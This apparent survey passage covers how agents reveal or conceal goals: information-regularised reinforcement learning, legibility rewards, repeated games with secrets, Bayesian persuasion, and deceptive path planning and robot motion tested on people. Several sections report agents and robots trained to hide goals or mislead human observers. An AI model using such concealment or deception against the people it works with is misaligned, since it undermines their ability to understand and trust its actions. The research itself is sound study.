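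Action information is the average of this divergence over the goals and the states Alice visits. It equals $I(A; G \mid S)$, the mutual information between goal and action given the state. The table gives its value for a single move when the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The last column gives Bob's chance of guessing the goal correctly if he knows Alice's policies.

| Alice's move if the goal is on the left | Her move if it is on the right | Action information | Bob guesses correctly |
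|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 1 bit | 100% |
| up | up | 0 bits | 50% |
| left ¾ of the time, otherwise right | left ¼ of the time, otherwise right | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| left 30% of the time, otherwise up | right 30% of the time, otherwise up | 0.30 bits | 65% |
| right | left | 1 bit | 100% |

When Alice goes left with probability 3/4 for one goal and 1/4 for the other, her average policy is half left and half right. The divergence is then $\tfrac34\log_2 1.5 + \tfrac14\log_2 0.5 \approx 0.19$ for either goal.

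If Alice always turns away from her goal, she still reveals a full bit, because Bob can learn to read her turns backwards. Unlike the legibility score for the robot arm, action information does not assume that the observer interprets actions in a particular way. With a negative coefficient, Alice therefore learns to act ambiguously and has no reason to use the same decoy every time.

When Alice's position already reveals something about her goal, the average policy should weight each goal by its probability given the state, but Strouse and colleagues always use the prior. This can make the measure too large, though never too small.

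During training, each step's reward goes up or down by $\beta$ times the divergence in that state. Alice learns to change her action in the current state and to head for states where she can disclose more, or less, later.

Bob may be unable to see Alice's actions. If she were a robot, for instance, her actions might be the torques on her joints, and he would see only where her arm went. For such cases Strouse and colleagues use state information, $I(S; G)$, which compares how often Alice is in a state under one goal with how often she is there overall:

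$$I(S; G) = \sum_g P(g) \sum_s p(s \mid g)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid g)}{p(s)}.$$

Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row of a 5 by 5 grid, and the goal is in the top left or top right corner. She needs four moves up and two sideways, in any order, and visits seven squares, counting the first and last. If she makes all her upward moves first, five of the seven squares are the same for both goals, so state information is 2/7 of a bit, or about 0.29 bits. If she makes both sideways moves first, the two routes share only the starting square, so state information is 6/7 of a bit, or about 0.86 bits.

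State information is harder to train with because the program has to count Alice's visits to each square under each goal. It must also account for the fact that a square becomes more revealing if she avoids it when pursuing the other goal.

### What happened when Alice hid the goal

In the first experiment, Alice and Bob each started on a random square of this grid. The reward was 1 for reaching the correct corner, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for walking into a wall. Alice trained alone for 100,000 steps with a coefficient of 0.025, 0 or −0.025. The researchers then froze her policy and trained Bob for 200,000 steps while he watched her. Bob had a small recurrent network whose memory of Alice's actions was a single number. He learned to make that number positive for one goal and negative for the other.

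With the positive coefficient, Alice moved sideways from her first step, while with the negative one she went up as far as she could before turning. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she disclosed it, and Alice beat him to it more often, by a similar margin. With a coefficient of 0, her routes were a random mixture, and Bob's results fell in between, closer to those when she disclosed the goal. Training on state information gave similar routes, since each move on this grid leads to a known square.

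Alice lost nothing by hiding or disclosing her goal here, because moves up and moves sideways are equally useful in any order. In the second experiment, she had to take a longer route to hide it. Each of two doors needed its own key, and Alice started between her two keys. A master key opened both doors but was on the longer route. Bob had his own keys and a shorter way to the doors, so if Alice went straight for a particular key, he could get to the matching door first.

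An Alice with a coefficient of 0 or 0.25 always took the short route, and Bob beat or tied her almost every time. With −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs and failed to in the rest. Bob beat or tied the Alices that fetched the key much less than half the time, because the longer route delayed the moment when they had to act on what they knew.

*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) describes a similar strategy. An agent connects its owner to websites through one of four servers. The fastest server depends on the owner's internet address, so using it gives the address away. With a penalty on disclosure, the agent used its first turn to buy a private connection, which made all four servers reasonably fast, and then used the same server every time. This reduced the information disclosed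 by each choice of server from almost 2 bits to less than 0.01. Adding random noise to the agent's choices instead still disclosed about 0.16 bits at the highest noise level, and earned a reward of 7.5, compared with 8.1 for the agent that bought the private connection.

Alice's results come from tiny worlds with two goals and five possible actions. For each coefficient, the researchers trained five Alices, and ten Bobs for each Alice. They reported only the best of the ten Bobs, to estimate how well a capable friend or rival could do. Using the best Bob makes the test harder for an Alice who hides the goal and easier for one who discloses it, since an ordinary friend might miss what the best Bob picked up. However, Bob's results hardly varied when Alice disclosed the goal.

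A more serious limit is that Alice must know in advance whether Bob will be a friend or a rival, because that determines the sign of the coefficient. If she trains for a friend and meets a rival, he will learn where to go from her first step. A single coefficient also cannot suit both a friend and a rival who are watching the same path.

### Why Bob may learn less than Alice discloses

Action information is the average amount of information that an observer would gain from Alice's action if they knew her policies exactly and applied Bayes' rule without error. No other observer can gain more from the same action, not even an adversary with unlimited computing power. Cundy and Ermon derive this limit from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation performed on an observation can add information about what caused it.

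Bob can easily gain less information than the limit allows. He had 200,000 steps to learn Alice's habits, whereas a stranger who met her once would have to guess them. Strouse and colleagues also note that Bob's program may be too simple to decode what he sees. The limit is therefore more useful to Alice when she is hiding her goal than when she is sharing it. If she discloses 0 bits, nobody can guess the goal better than chance, but Bob may still fail to work it out if she discloses 1 bit.

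To hide something, Alice has to measure correctly how much she discloses. In another of Cundy and Ermon's experiments, an agent kept a particle near the centre of a plane while hiding one of its two coordinates. They estimated the disclosure with a network limited to bell-shaped distributions, and training brought this estimate down to zero. A more flexible estimate showed the disclosure rising again in the later steps. An observer who didn't assume a bell shape could have used the information that the network failed to detect.

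A whole path can also disclose more than the limit set on a single action. If Alice goes left three times in four for one goal and once in four for the other, her first move discloses 0.19 bits and her first two moves together disclose 0.33 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures what an entire path discloses. The total can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, which is 1 bit for two goals and 2 bits for four. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the maximum is still 1 bit. Adding up action information step by step can exceed this maximum, because Alice earns credit for disclosure on every square she crosses towards the left corner, though Bob may already have known the goal from her first move.

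Bob can guess the goal less accurately even when Alice discloses more information about it. Strouse and colleagues argue that with two goals, reducing Bob's uncertainty amounts to reducing his chance of error. This is true of any single belief, but it can fail on average. In the table, the Alice who goes sideways 30% of the time and otherwise goes up discloses 0.30 bits, and Bob guesses correctly 65% of the time. The Alice who goes left with probability 3/4 or 1/4, depending on the goal, discloses 0.19 bits, but Bob guesses correctly 75% of the time, so she is the better partner if he only needs a good guess.

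The number of bits also doesn't measure whether anyone reached their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person with two possible goals who uses a device that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Someone who observes the outcomes gains 0.9 bits of information about what the person wanted. If the device is rewired to deliver the other goal instead, the observer still gains 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they wanted.

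### Agents that model their observer

Later researchers modelled the observer again. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an agent estimates what its partner currently believes about its goal and earns extra reward for each action that brings that belief closer to the truth. As printed, the formula gives infinity whenever the partner has any doubt. If its two distributions are swapped, an action that doubles the probability of the true goal earns 1 bit times a coefficient $\beta$.

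Like the legibility score, and unlike action information, this reward penalises a misleading turn. Its total over a whole path also stays within the ceiling. With four equally likely goals, an agent can earn at most 2 bits for taking its partner from complete uncertainty to certainty. Going round in circles earns nothing, as long as the partner holds the same belief each time the agent returns to a square.

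Liu and colleagues tested the method in a maze with four exits. A leader knew which exit to take, and a follower had to infer it and get there too. Without the extra reward, the follower identified the exit in under 70% of rounds and needed nearly half the journey to do it. As the reward's coefficient rose, the follower's accuracy climbed to nearly 100% and the time it needed almost halved. But the team's score peaked at a coefficient of 0.01 and fell sharply at 0.1, probably because the leader was spending too much effort on being understood.

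A second test had three agents, six landmarks and continuous movement. The first agent knew the target, the second could see only the first, and the third could see only the second. The table gives average scores for both tests, where higher is better.

| Learning method | Legibility reward | Maze | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action is | yes | 0.89 | – |
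| Q-learning, each agent on its own | no | 0.54 | – |
| VDN, which adds up the agents' separate values | no | 0.49 | −1.88 |
| SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning | yes | −0.19 | – |
| DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network | yes | −0.11 | −1.88 |
| DDPG, a method for continuous actions | yes | – | −1.39 |

The best score in each test came from a method with the legibility reward, but the choice of learning method mattered at least as much. In the maze, SARSA and DQN scored below plain Q-learning despite the extra reward, and among the landmarks DQN only matched VDN. The landmark comparison also favours the new method because the methods without a legibility reward had no component for inferring goals either. A fairer test keeps the method and changes only the reward's coefficient. In the maze, the reward raised SARSA's success rate from 15% to 20% and DQN's by 10%, which are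 real gains but much smaller than the table suggests.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes a reinforcement learner with a similar aim. The learner takes detours around areas that would reward it if it had a different goal, and the detours grow as legibility is given more weight.

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* tests whether a team benefits if only its leader is legible. The leader's reward is higher the more strongly its action points to its true goal, based on how useful that action would be for each possible goal. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so the follower doesn't need to remember earlier moves. The researchers first trained the whole team to do the task efficiently, then retrained the leader to be legible alongside its efficient partner. They compared this team with one whose leader was only efficient.

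In the first task, two agents had to collect six items of food on a grid, picking up each one together. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each team on each of seven grid sizes. The team with the legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of them. The teams showed no clear difference on the 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 grids, averaging 38 steps against 39 and 54 against 55. The legible leader's follower identified the next item up to one step sooner on the small grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the large ones. The paper reports this difference as significant on every grid, although the p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08.

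In the second task, two agents hunted seven prey. On a 10 by 10 grid, the team with a legible leader needed about 90 steps instead of 113. On the larger grids, teams with and without a legible leader took equally long, around 135 steps at 15 by 15 and 315 at 20 by 20. This was true on the 15 by 15 grid even though the legible leader's follower worked out the next target sooner.

The prey kept as far from the hunters as they could, so they did not exploit the leader's clarity. The disadvantage more likely came from the leader's detours. The researchers suggest that on large grids a direct chase leaves the prey less time to gather in clusters, which makes up for the follower's slower guesses. They propose a leader that is legible while the prey are scattered and switches to a direct chase when clusters begin to form.

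## A repeated game in which using a secret gives it away

Strouse and colleagues chose in advance whether to train Alice to disclose her goal or hide it. In one family of games between opponents, the payoffs alone determine how much an informed player should give away, from nothing to everything. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed the theory of these games between 1965 and 1968 while studying arms control negotiations. Their papers from that time are collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

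Each game has two payoff tables, $a$ and $b$, which both players know. It runs as follows.

1. Chance picks table $a$ with probability $p$ and table $b$ otherwise. The informed player learns which table it is, and the observer doesn't.
2. The informed player chooses a row and the observer chooses a column, at the same time. The observer owes her the number in that cell of the true table.
3. Both players see the row and the column, but the observer does not find out what he owes.
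4. They play again with the same table, and continue for a very long time.

She wants the highest average payment per round and he wants the lowest, so the game is zero-sum. Her choice of row earns her money, and he may also learn something about the table from it, which makes it an implicit signal.

Suppose the two tables are equally likely and look like this:

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

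If they played only once, she should choose the top row under $a$ and the bottom row under $b$. He would have to guess the column, so her expected payoff would be 1/2. But in a repeated game, he can tell from her first row which table is in force. From the second round on, he plays right under $a$ and left under $b$, and she receives 0. If she keeps using her secret openly, her long-run average payoff is therefore 0.

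She could also ignore the secret and toss a coin between the rows in every round. This is pooling behaviour, so he learns nothing from it. Whichever column he picks, she receives 1 a quarter of the time. Averaging 1/4 per round for ever is better for her than getting 1/2 once and nothing afterwards.

### Splitting the observer's belief

An informed player who ignores her secret is in effect playing the average of the two tables, $p\,a + (1-p)\,b$. Let $u(p)$ be the value of that average game, which is the expected payment she can guarantee herself and he can stop her from exceeding. In the example, the average table has $p$ in the top left corner, $1-p$ in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. She plays the top row with probability $1-p$, so that he expects to pay the same in either column, and $u(p) = p(1-p)$.

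She can also reveal something about the secret first and ignore the secret afterwards. She does this using what Renault (2018) calls the splitting lemma in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as the book. Suppose she wants the observer to end up with one of several beliefs $q_s$, each with probability $\lambda_s$. She can arrange this if the beliefs average out to the prior, $\sum_s \lambda_s q_s = p$. Under table $a$ she sends message $s$ with probability $\lambda_s q_s / p$, and under table $b$ with probability $\lambda_s (1-q_s)/(1-p)$. Her opening moves can serve as the message, because a few rounds don't affect a long-run average. Once he holds the belief $q_s$, she ignores the secret and earns $u(q_s)$ per round.

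The best she can do in this way is

$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) = \max \sum_s \lambda_s\, u(q_s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \lambda_s q_s = p.$$

This is the concave envelope of $u$, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. A string stretched over the graph of $u$ traces it, following the graph over the hills and crossing the valleys in a straight line. Aumann and Maschler proved that $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$ is the long-run value of the game, so she can't do better by any other method, such as letting the secret out slowly.

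In the example, $u(p) = p(1-p)$ is concave, so the string lies along the curve everywhere. Any split would lower her average payoff, so she should reveal nothing, and the game is worth 1/4 to her.

If each 1 in the tables is replaced with −1, she loses 1 when she plays the top row under $a$ against left, or the bottom row under $b$ against right. The function becomes $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, which is 0 at the two ends and negative in between. The string is flat at 0, so she should split his belief into certainty about one table or the other. She does this by playing the bottom row under $a$ and the top row under $b$, which is separating behaviour. He knows the table after one round but can't use that knowledge, because the row she plays contains only zeros. If she had ignored her secret, she would have lost 1/4 per round.

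The last pair of tables calls for a partial disclosure:

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table below gives what each column costs him on average if she ignores the secret and plays the better row for his belief.

| His probability for $a$ | Left | Middle | Right | Cheapest column, $u(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
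| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the observer is sure which table is in play, he can keep her earnings at zero by choosing left or middle, depending on the table. If he thinks the tables are equally likely, he can do the same by choosing right, where her gains and losses cancel out. If he gives one table a probability of 1/4 or 3/4, no column keeps her earnings at zero. So if the tables are equally likely at the start, she earns nothing by hiding the secret or fully revealing it, but she earns 1 per round if she moves his belief to 1/4 or 3/4.

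To do that, she makes one random choice before the first round. Under $a$ she picks the top row with probability 3/4, and under $b$ with probability 1/4. She then plays that row in every round. If he sees the top row, his probability for $a$ rises to 3/4, and if he sees the bottom row, it falls to 1/4. Her first move discloses 0.19 bits, and her later moves disclose nothing because they repeat it.

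### How long the advantage lasts

The proof that she can't beat the envelope relies on a limit to how much the observer's beliefs can change. He learns from her row only to the extent that her behaviour differs between the tables. The expected change in his belief after a round equals the expected distance between her behaviour under the true table and her average behaviour. Her expected payment in a round is therefore at most $u$ at his current belief, plus the largest payoff $M$ times the expected change in his belief (adding the changes for $a$ and for $b$).

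A Bayesian observer's expected belief tomorrow is his belief today, so the squared changes in his probability for $a$ add up to at most $p(1-p)$ on average, however long the game lasts. His belief therefore eventually almost stops moving. After that she earns no more than $u$ at the belief where it has settled, and the average of $u$ over those final beliefs can't exceed $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$.

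With a finite number of rounds $T$, she can do better than the envelope, but only by a limited amount. Renault gives the bounds

$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) \;\le\; v_T(p) \;\le\; \operatorname{cav} u(p) + \frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $v_T(p)$ is the value per round of the game with two tables and $T$ rounds. At $p = 1/2$ the correction is at most $M/\sqrt{T}$. In the game where she should hide her secret, the largest payoff is 1, so over 100 rounds she can average at most 0.35 instead of 0.25.

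The exact values are easy to work out for a few rounds. One round is worth 1/2. With two rounds, she should toss a coin in the first and use the secret in the second, when he no longer has time to exploit what he learns, for an average of 3/8. With three rounds the value is 1/3, which she can still get by hiding the secret until the last round. With four rounds, waiting until the end would give 0.3125, but she can get 0.321 if her first move matches the table with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. So a deadline can make some early disclosure worthwhile, even in a game where she should disclose nothing in the long run.

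Zamir (1971), in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information*, showed that in some games the correction really does shrink only as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, while in others it shrinks about as fast as $(\log T)/T$ or $1/T$. One of the slow games has these tables:

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

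Here the secret adds nothing to the long-run average payoff, since $u$ and its envelope are 0 at every belief. But at $p = 1/2$ the average value per round over $T$ rounds is close to $0.4/\sqrt{T}$ when $T$ is large. Over 100 rounds, that is about 0.04 per round, or about 4 in total. The total keeps growing as the game gets longer, even though the average falls.

A secret may have more than two possible values. With $d$ possible tables, the older bound on the correction grows like $\sqrt{d-1}$, which makes it useless when there are more tables than rounds. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Neyman, 2012) replaced it with $M\sqrt{2 \ln d / T}$. For 1,000 tables and 10,000 rounds, the maximum correction falls from 0.32 to 0.037 times the largest payoff. A finer version uses the entropy of the prior, so she has less to gain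 if the observer starts out fairly sure of the answer.

Nowik and Zamir point out in *The game for the speed of convergence in repeated games of incomplete information* that, in an endless game, she can keep her average at or above the long-run value throughout. The players then compete only over how quickly the average comes down, which he wants to speed up and she wants to delay.

### What the observer has to know

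The proof gives the observer a belief that he updates by Bayes' rule, but in a real game he couldn't calculate it because he wouldn't know her strategy. He can still limit her payoff to the envelope without any beliefs about her. Renault describes a method for this that builds on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell.

The observer sets a ceiling on his average payment under each table so that the average of the two ceilings, weighted by the prior, is $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$. In the game where she should hide her secret, both ceilings are 1/4 at $p = 1/2$. After every round, he uses the moves he has seen to work out what his average payment so far would be if the table were $a$ and if it were $b$. If only the average for $a$ is above 1/4, he plays right, because he pays nothing for that move under $a$. If both are above 1/4, he randomises, and he is more likely to play right the larger the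 excess for $a$. With excesses of 0.02 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$, he plays right two-thirds of the time.

Both averages eventually fall to their ceilings, whatever she does. The observer therefore doesn't need to be especially clever, as long as he knows both tables and the prior, sees every move and keeps accurate accounts.

The value depends heavily on what he sees. Renault gives a general version of the theorem, in which $u$ is the most she can earn while keeping the probability of each of his observations the same under every table. For the game with the 1s, again with equally likely tables, this gives the following values.

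| What the observer sees | Her long-run average | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | use the secret in every round |
| the rows she plays | 1/4 | ignore the secret |
| her rows and what he owes | 0 | nothing helps |

In the last case, a payment of 1 immediately reveals which table is in use. She can avoid such a payment only by playing rows that never earn anything, but those rows differ between the tables, so playing them also reveals the table. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) adapts the method of ceilings for an observer who has only partial information, such as a noisy report of each move.

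The informed player also needs to know the observer's prior to decide how to split his belief. Renault reports an example by Sorin and Zamir in which she knows the table but not the prior, and the game has no long-run value. The most she can guarantee is less than the least he can hold her to, so the theory no longer determines how much her secret is worth.

### A prosecutor and a judge

So far, whatever one player gained, the other lost. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) applies the same construction to a sender and an observer whose interests may overlap. The sender chooses a rule for what to disclose, and the observer sees the rule and the resulting message before acting. The paper replaces $u$ with the sender's expected payoff at each belief, given that the observer acts on that belief in their own interest. The concave envelope of this function gives the most the sender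 can achieve with any rule.

The sender should disclose nothing if the function is concave and everything if it is convex. Otherwise, the answer depends on the prior. If the envelope touches the function at the prior, the sender should say nothing. If the envelope lies above the function there, the sender should split the observer's belief between the points where the envelope's straight segment meets the graph.

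The agent heading for A or B is a simple case if turning doesn't lower its payoff. With a friend who guesses the more likely goal, the agent's expected payoff is $4\max(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the friend's probability for A. This function is V-shaped and therefore convex, so the agent should disclose its goal fully. With a rival, the payoff is $-4\max(p, 1-p)$, which is concave, so the agent should disclose nothing.

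In this kind of persuasion, a sender never gains by informing an observer whose interests are exactly opposed. The informed player with the −1 tables gained even though her game was zero-sum, because she had moves of her own to make. She didn't want to inform her opponent, but she couldn't use her secret without revealing it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

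The prosecutor's payoff is 0 if the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so at the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6. The prosecutor should therefore split the judge's belief between 0 and 0.5. An investigation does this if it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works and that only 30 are guilty.

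The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as by acquitting everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information. If the prior probability of guilt had been 0.6, the judge would have convicted everyone anyway, and the prosecutor would have gained nothing by disclosing anything.

### What fails without commitment

The prosecutor in this example chooses the investigation first and must then report the result honestly. Without that obligation, a prosecutor whose investigation cleared the defendant would report the opposite to get a conviction. The judge would expect this and ignore the report.

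Suppose instead that the prosecutor learns whether the defendant is guilty and can either prove guilt or stay silent. The prosecutor then proves guilt whenever possible, so the judge takes silence as a sign of innocence.

| What the prosecutor can do | Share of defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| say anything, with no proof | 0% |
| prove guilt or stay silent | 30% |
| commit to a rule in advance | 60% |

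Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender never gains more from communicating without commitment than with it. The envelope is therefore an upper limit, and a sender who can't make a binding promise may fall well short of it.

A sender may be bound by an announced rule only some of the time. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which the sender announces a rule, learns the truth and may then secretly change the message. The observer receives the message from the announced rule with a fixed probability, and the revised one otherwise. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who can revise will always choose to incriminate. If the announced rule applies with a probability of at least 4/7, the prosecutor can allow for this by announcing a stricter rule, and still get 60% of defendants convicted. Below 4/7, there are too many false reports even if the announced rule is perfectly honest, so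 the judge never convicts.

Real senders sometimes bind themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that fix a coarse grading policy, medical researchers who have to register a trial before they enrol anyone, and American prosecutors, who must hand over material evidence that favours the accused. The prosecutor in the example also needs full control over what the investigation can find, and an unexpected witness would spoil the plan. Kamenica (2019) explains that senders can get the same outcomes without a binding promise about messages if they publicly choose how much they will find out and can prove whatever they then decide to reveal.

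The informed player in the repeated game had no way to commit to a strategy, but she could still split the observer's belief. In the game with three columns, she has to pick the top row with probability 3/4 under $a$, and nobody can check whether she did. But the observer can respond to the top row by mixing middle and right equally, and to the bottom row by mixing left and right equally. He loses 1 on average with either response under either table, so she earns the same from both rows and has no reason to change the probabilities. The prosecutor isn't indifferent in this way, because a report that clears the defendant always earns less than one that incriminates.

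When the players of a repeated game have partly shared interests, this indifference becomes an extra condition. In the equilibria that Renault describes, every message the informed player might send under a given table must give her the same payoff. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, a paper on patient players, imposes a similar condition, that neither type of informed player would want to imitate the other. Some splits would raise her payoff but fail this test, so she can't use them without commitment. Renault also cites a result of Shalev's that if the observer's payoffs are the same under every table, full disclosure can achieve any equilibrium payoffs.

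### When the secret changes or time is short

The theorem assumes that the table never changes. Renault discusses a version of the game with the 1s in which, after each round, the table stays the same with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise switches. If $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is $\alpha/(4\alpha - 1)$. At $\alpha = 1/2$ every round has a fresh secret, so she can use each one openly and earn 1/2. She earns 0.4 at $\alpha = 2/3$, and 0.25 when the secret is permanent. She can reveal more when what the observer learns soon goes out of date. The calculation quickly gets harder as the secret lasts longer, and Renault leaves the value at $\alpha = 0.9$ open.

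Patience matters too, since the theorem ignores any finite number of early rounds. Suppose later payments count for less, and the informed player must choose between using her secret openly and never using it. Open use earns 1/2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while hiding earns 1/4 in every round. Open use is better only if the first round counts for more than all the later rounds together. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) considers ways to score an endless game other than the long-run average. The concave envelope still gives the most that the informed player can guarantee, but the observer can't always prevent her from getting more.

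Her best strategy also depends on how capable the observer is. If he ignored her moves and tossed a coin between left and right in every round, she could use her secret openly and earn 1/2 per round for ever, but only 1/4 by hiding it. In theory she should still hide it, because hiding guarantees her 1/4 against any observer, including one who has tracked her moves from the start. If she uses the secret on the assumption that he will ignore her moves, and he later looks back over them, she can't make the table secret again and earns nothing from then on.

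Finding the best strategy can be difficult for her too. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe software agents facing the same trade-off between exploiting information now and concealing it for later. They note that theorists had characterised optimal strategies for infinitely repeated games, but that nobody had yet studied algorithms for computing them.

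## A route watched by friends and rivals at once

A convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five destinations, and someone watching the road will send an assassin ahead once they know which one. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, use this example to ask which route hides a destination for longest. The convoy can use a decoy, heading for a wrong destination so that the observer believes it is going there, or ambiguity, keeping to a route that fits several destinations equally well. A successful decoy sends the assassin to the wrong place, whereas ambiguity leaves the observer to guess, and they may guess correctly.

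Neither method works all the way to the goal. Masters and Sardina assume an observer who compares detours, like the one watching the robot arm, and they count a step as deceptive unless the true goal is the observer's single favourite. Let $a$ be the shortest distance from the start to the true goal, $b$ the distance from the start to another goal, and $c$ the distance between the two goals. At a point between the goals, $x$ away from the true one, the two detours are equal when $x - a = (c - x) - b$, so

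$$x = \frac{c + a - b}{2}.$$

Moving any closer to the true goal than this reveals it. With more than two goals, the smallest value of $x$ sets the limit.

In the cup example, both cups are 5 units from the start and 6 units apart, so the goal can't stay hidden once the hand is within 3 units of cup A.

| Route to cup A | Total length | Distance left when A becomes the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| directly to A | 5 | 5 |
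| straight up for 2 units, then to A | 5.61 | 3.61 |
| straight up for 4 units, then across to A | 7 | 3 |
| to cup B first, then across to A | 11 | 3 |

The first bit of concealment adds little to the route's length, but further concealment adds more. Visiting B makes the route 4 units longer than the best ambiguous route without keeping the goal hidden any closer to A, though it does make the observer believe the wrong cup is the goal.

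Masters and Sardina found a similar gap in 50 problems set on video-game maps, each with four possible goals. The shortest routes averaged 216 in length. Going to a decoy first raised the average to 375, while the shortest route that stayed deceptive up to the limit averaged only 249. The observer in these tests was a formula. A person who saw the convoy drive through the decoy destination without stopping would rule it out at once, but the formula would keep ranking it highly for a while.

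### Fooling people once and fooling them again

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) tested deception on people in seven studies. They first asked six people to draw misleading paths for a dot with two or three possible goals. In the two-goal scenes, about two-thirds of the paths exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal. Another 14% switched between the goals, and 5% stayed ambiguous.

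The researchers reproduced all three strategies with the formula for legible motion. Exaggerating motion maximises the probability the observer assigns to a decoy goal. Switching motion makes first one goal and then the other look likely. Ambiguous motion keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible. When 313 people watched parts of these paths and guessed the goal, the exaggerating path misled them most and the switching path least. Many said the dot on the ambiguous path was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle.

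In a study with 120 participants, the exaggerating path also misled people when a real robot arm followed it. Some reasoned that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. When the arm then turned towards that bottle, some assumed it was only adjusting its grip.

Twelve people then played a game in which they had to work out which of two bottles the robot would grab, and take that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated it a better adversary and trusted it less, and both changes were statistically significant. Only seven thought the robot had meant to deceive them. Two others attributed the deception to a programmer, and three thought the arm had to move that way. One player who saw the deception as intentional didn't lose trust in the robot, because it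 had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

The last study tried to deceive the same people repeatedly. Fifty-one people watched a dot in six different scenes, guessed its goal halfway through each one and then saw where it went. One group always saw motion exaggerated towards the decoy, and another always saw ambiguous motion. In the first round, exaggerated motion fooled everyone who saw it, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggerated motion fooled significantly fewer people than ambiguous motion did. People had probably begun to take movement towards the decoy as a sign that the goal was elsewhere, just as Bob could work out Alice's goal when she always turned away from it.

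A third group saw a mixture of lies and truthful, legible motion. Dragan and colleagues derived it from a game in which the observer either trusts or distrusts the robot, and the robot's best strategy is to lie half the time. Over the six rounds, the mixture fooled people more often than either of the other strategies, partly by luck. The robot happened to lie in four rounds, so anyone who always believed it would have been wrong two-thirds of the time. The researchers expect the mixture's advantage over ambiguity to disappear in a longer series.

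### What concealment costs

An agent with little time to spare may have to give up deception. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, used recorded traffic speeds to plan a drive through Manhattan. The driver needed at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. The best plan was the shortest route when the limit was 30 minutes, but a 40-minute limit left time to cross town towards the decoy destination first.

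In *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal*, Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017) worked out how much time an agent needs to reach a secret goal if the observer knows its strategy. In one of their examples, a criminal moves between locations, one of which holds incriminating evidence. The police see every move and know how the criminal chooses routes, but they can make only one raid. They win if they raid the right place by the time the criminal gets there.

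Suppose that every location is equally likely to be the goal. Let $w$ be the average number of steps that the criminal is willing to take, and $d$ the largest number of steps between any two locations. If the criminal plays as well as possible, the police win with a probability $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2w+1} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{2}{w-d}.$$

For journeys much longer than $d$, doubling the time therefore roughly halves the risk.

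The lower bound comes from a plan for the police. If the journey takes $w$ steps on average, there must be some moment at which the criminal arrives with a probability of at least $1/(2w+1)$. The police wait for that moment and raid wherever the criminal is. To achieve the upper bound, the criminal randomly picks a long stretch of path that includes the goal, goes to its start and follows it to the goal. Even if the police knew the stretch in advance, they would have little reason to prefer one place on it to another.

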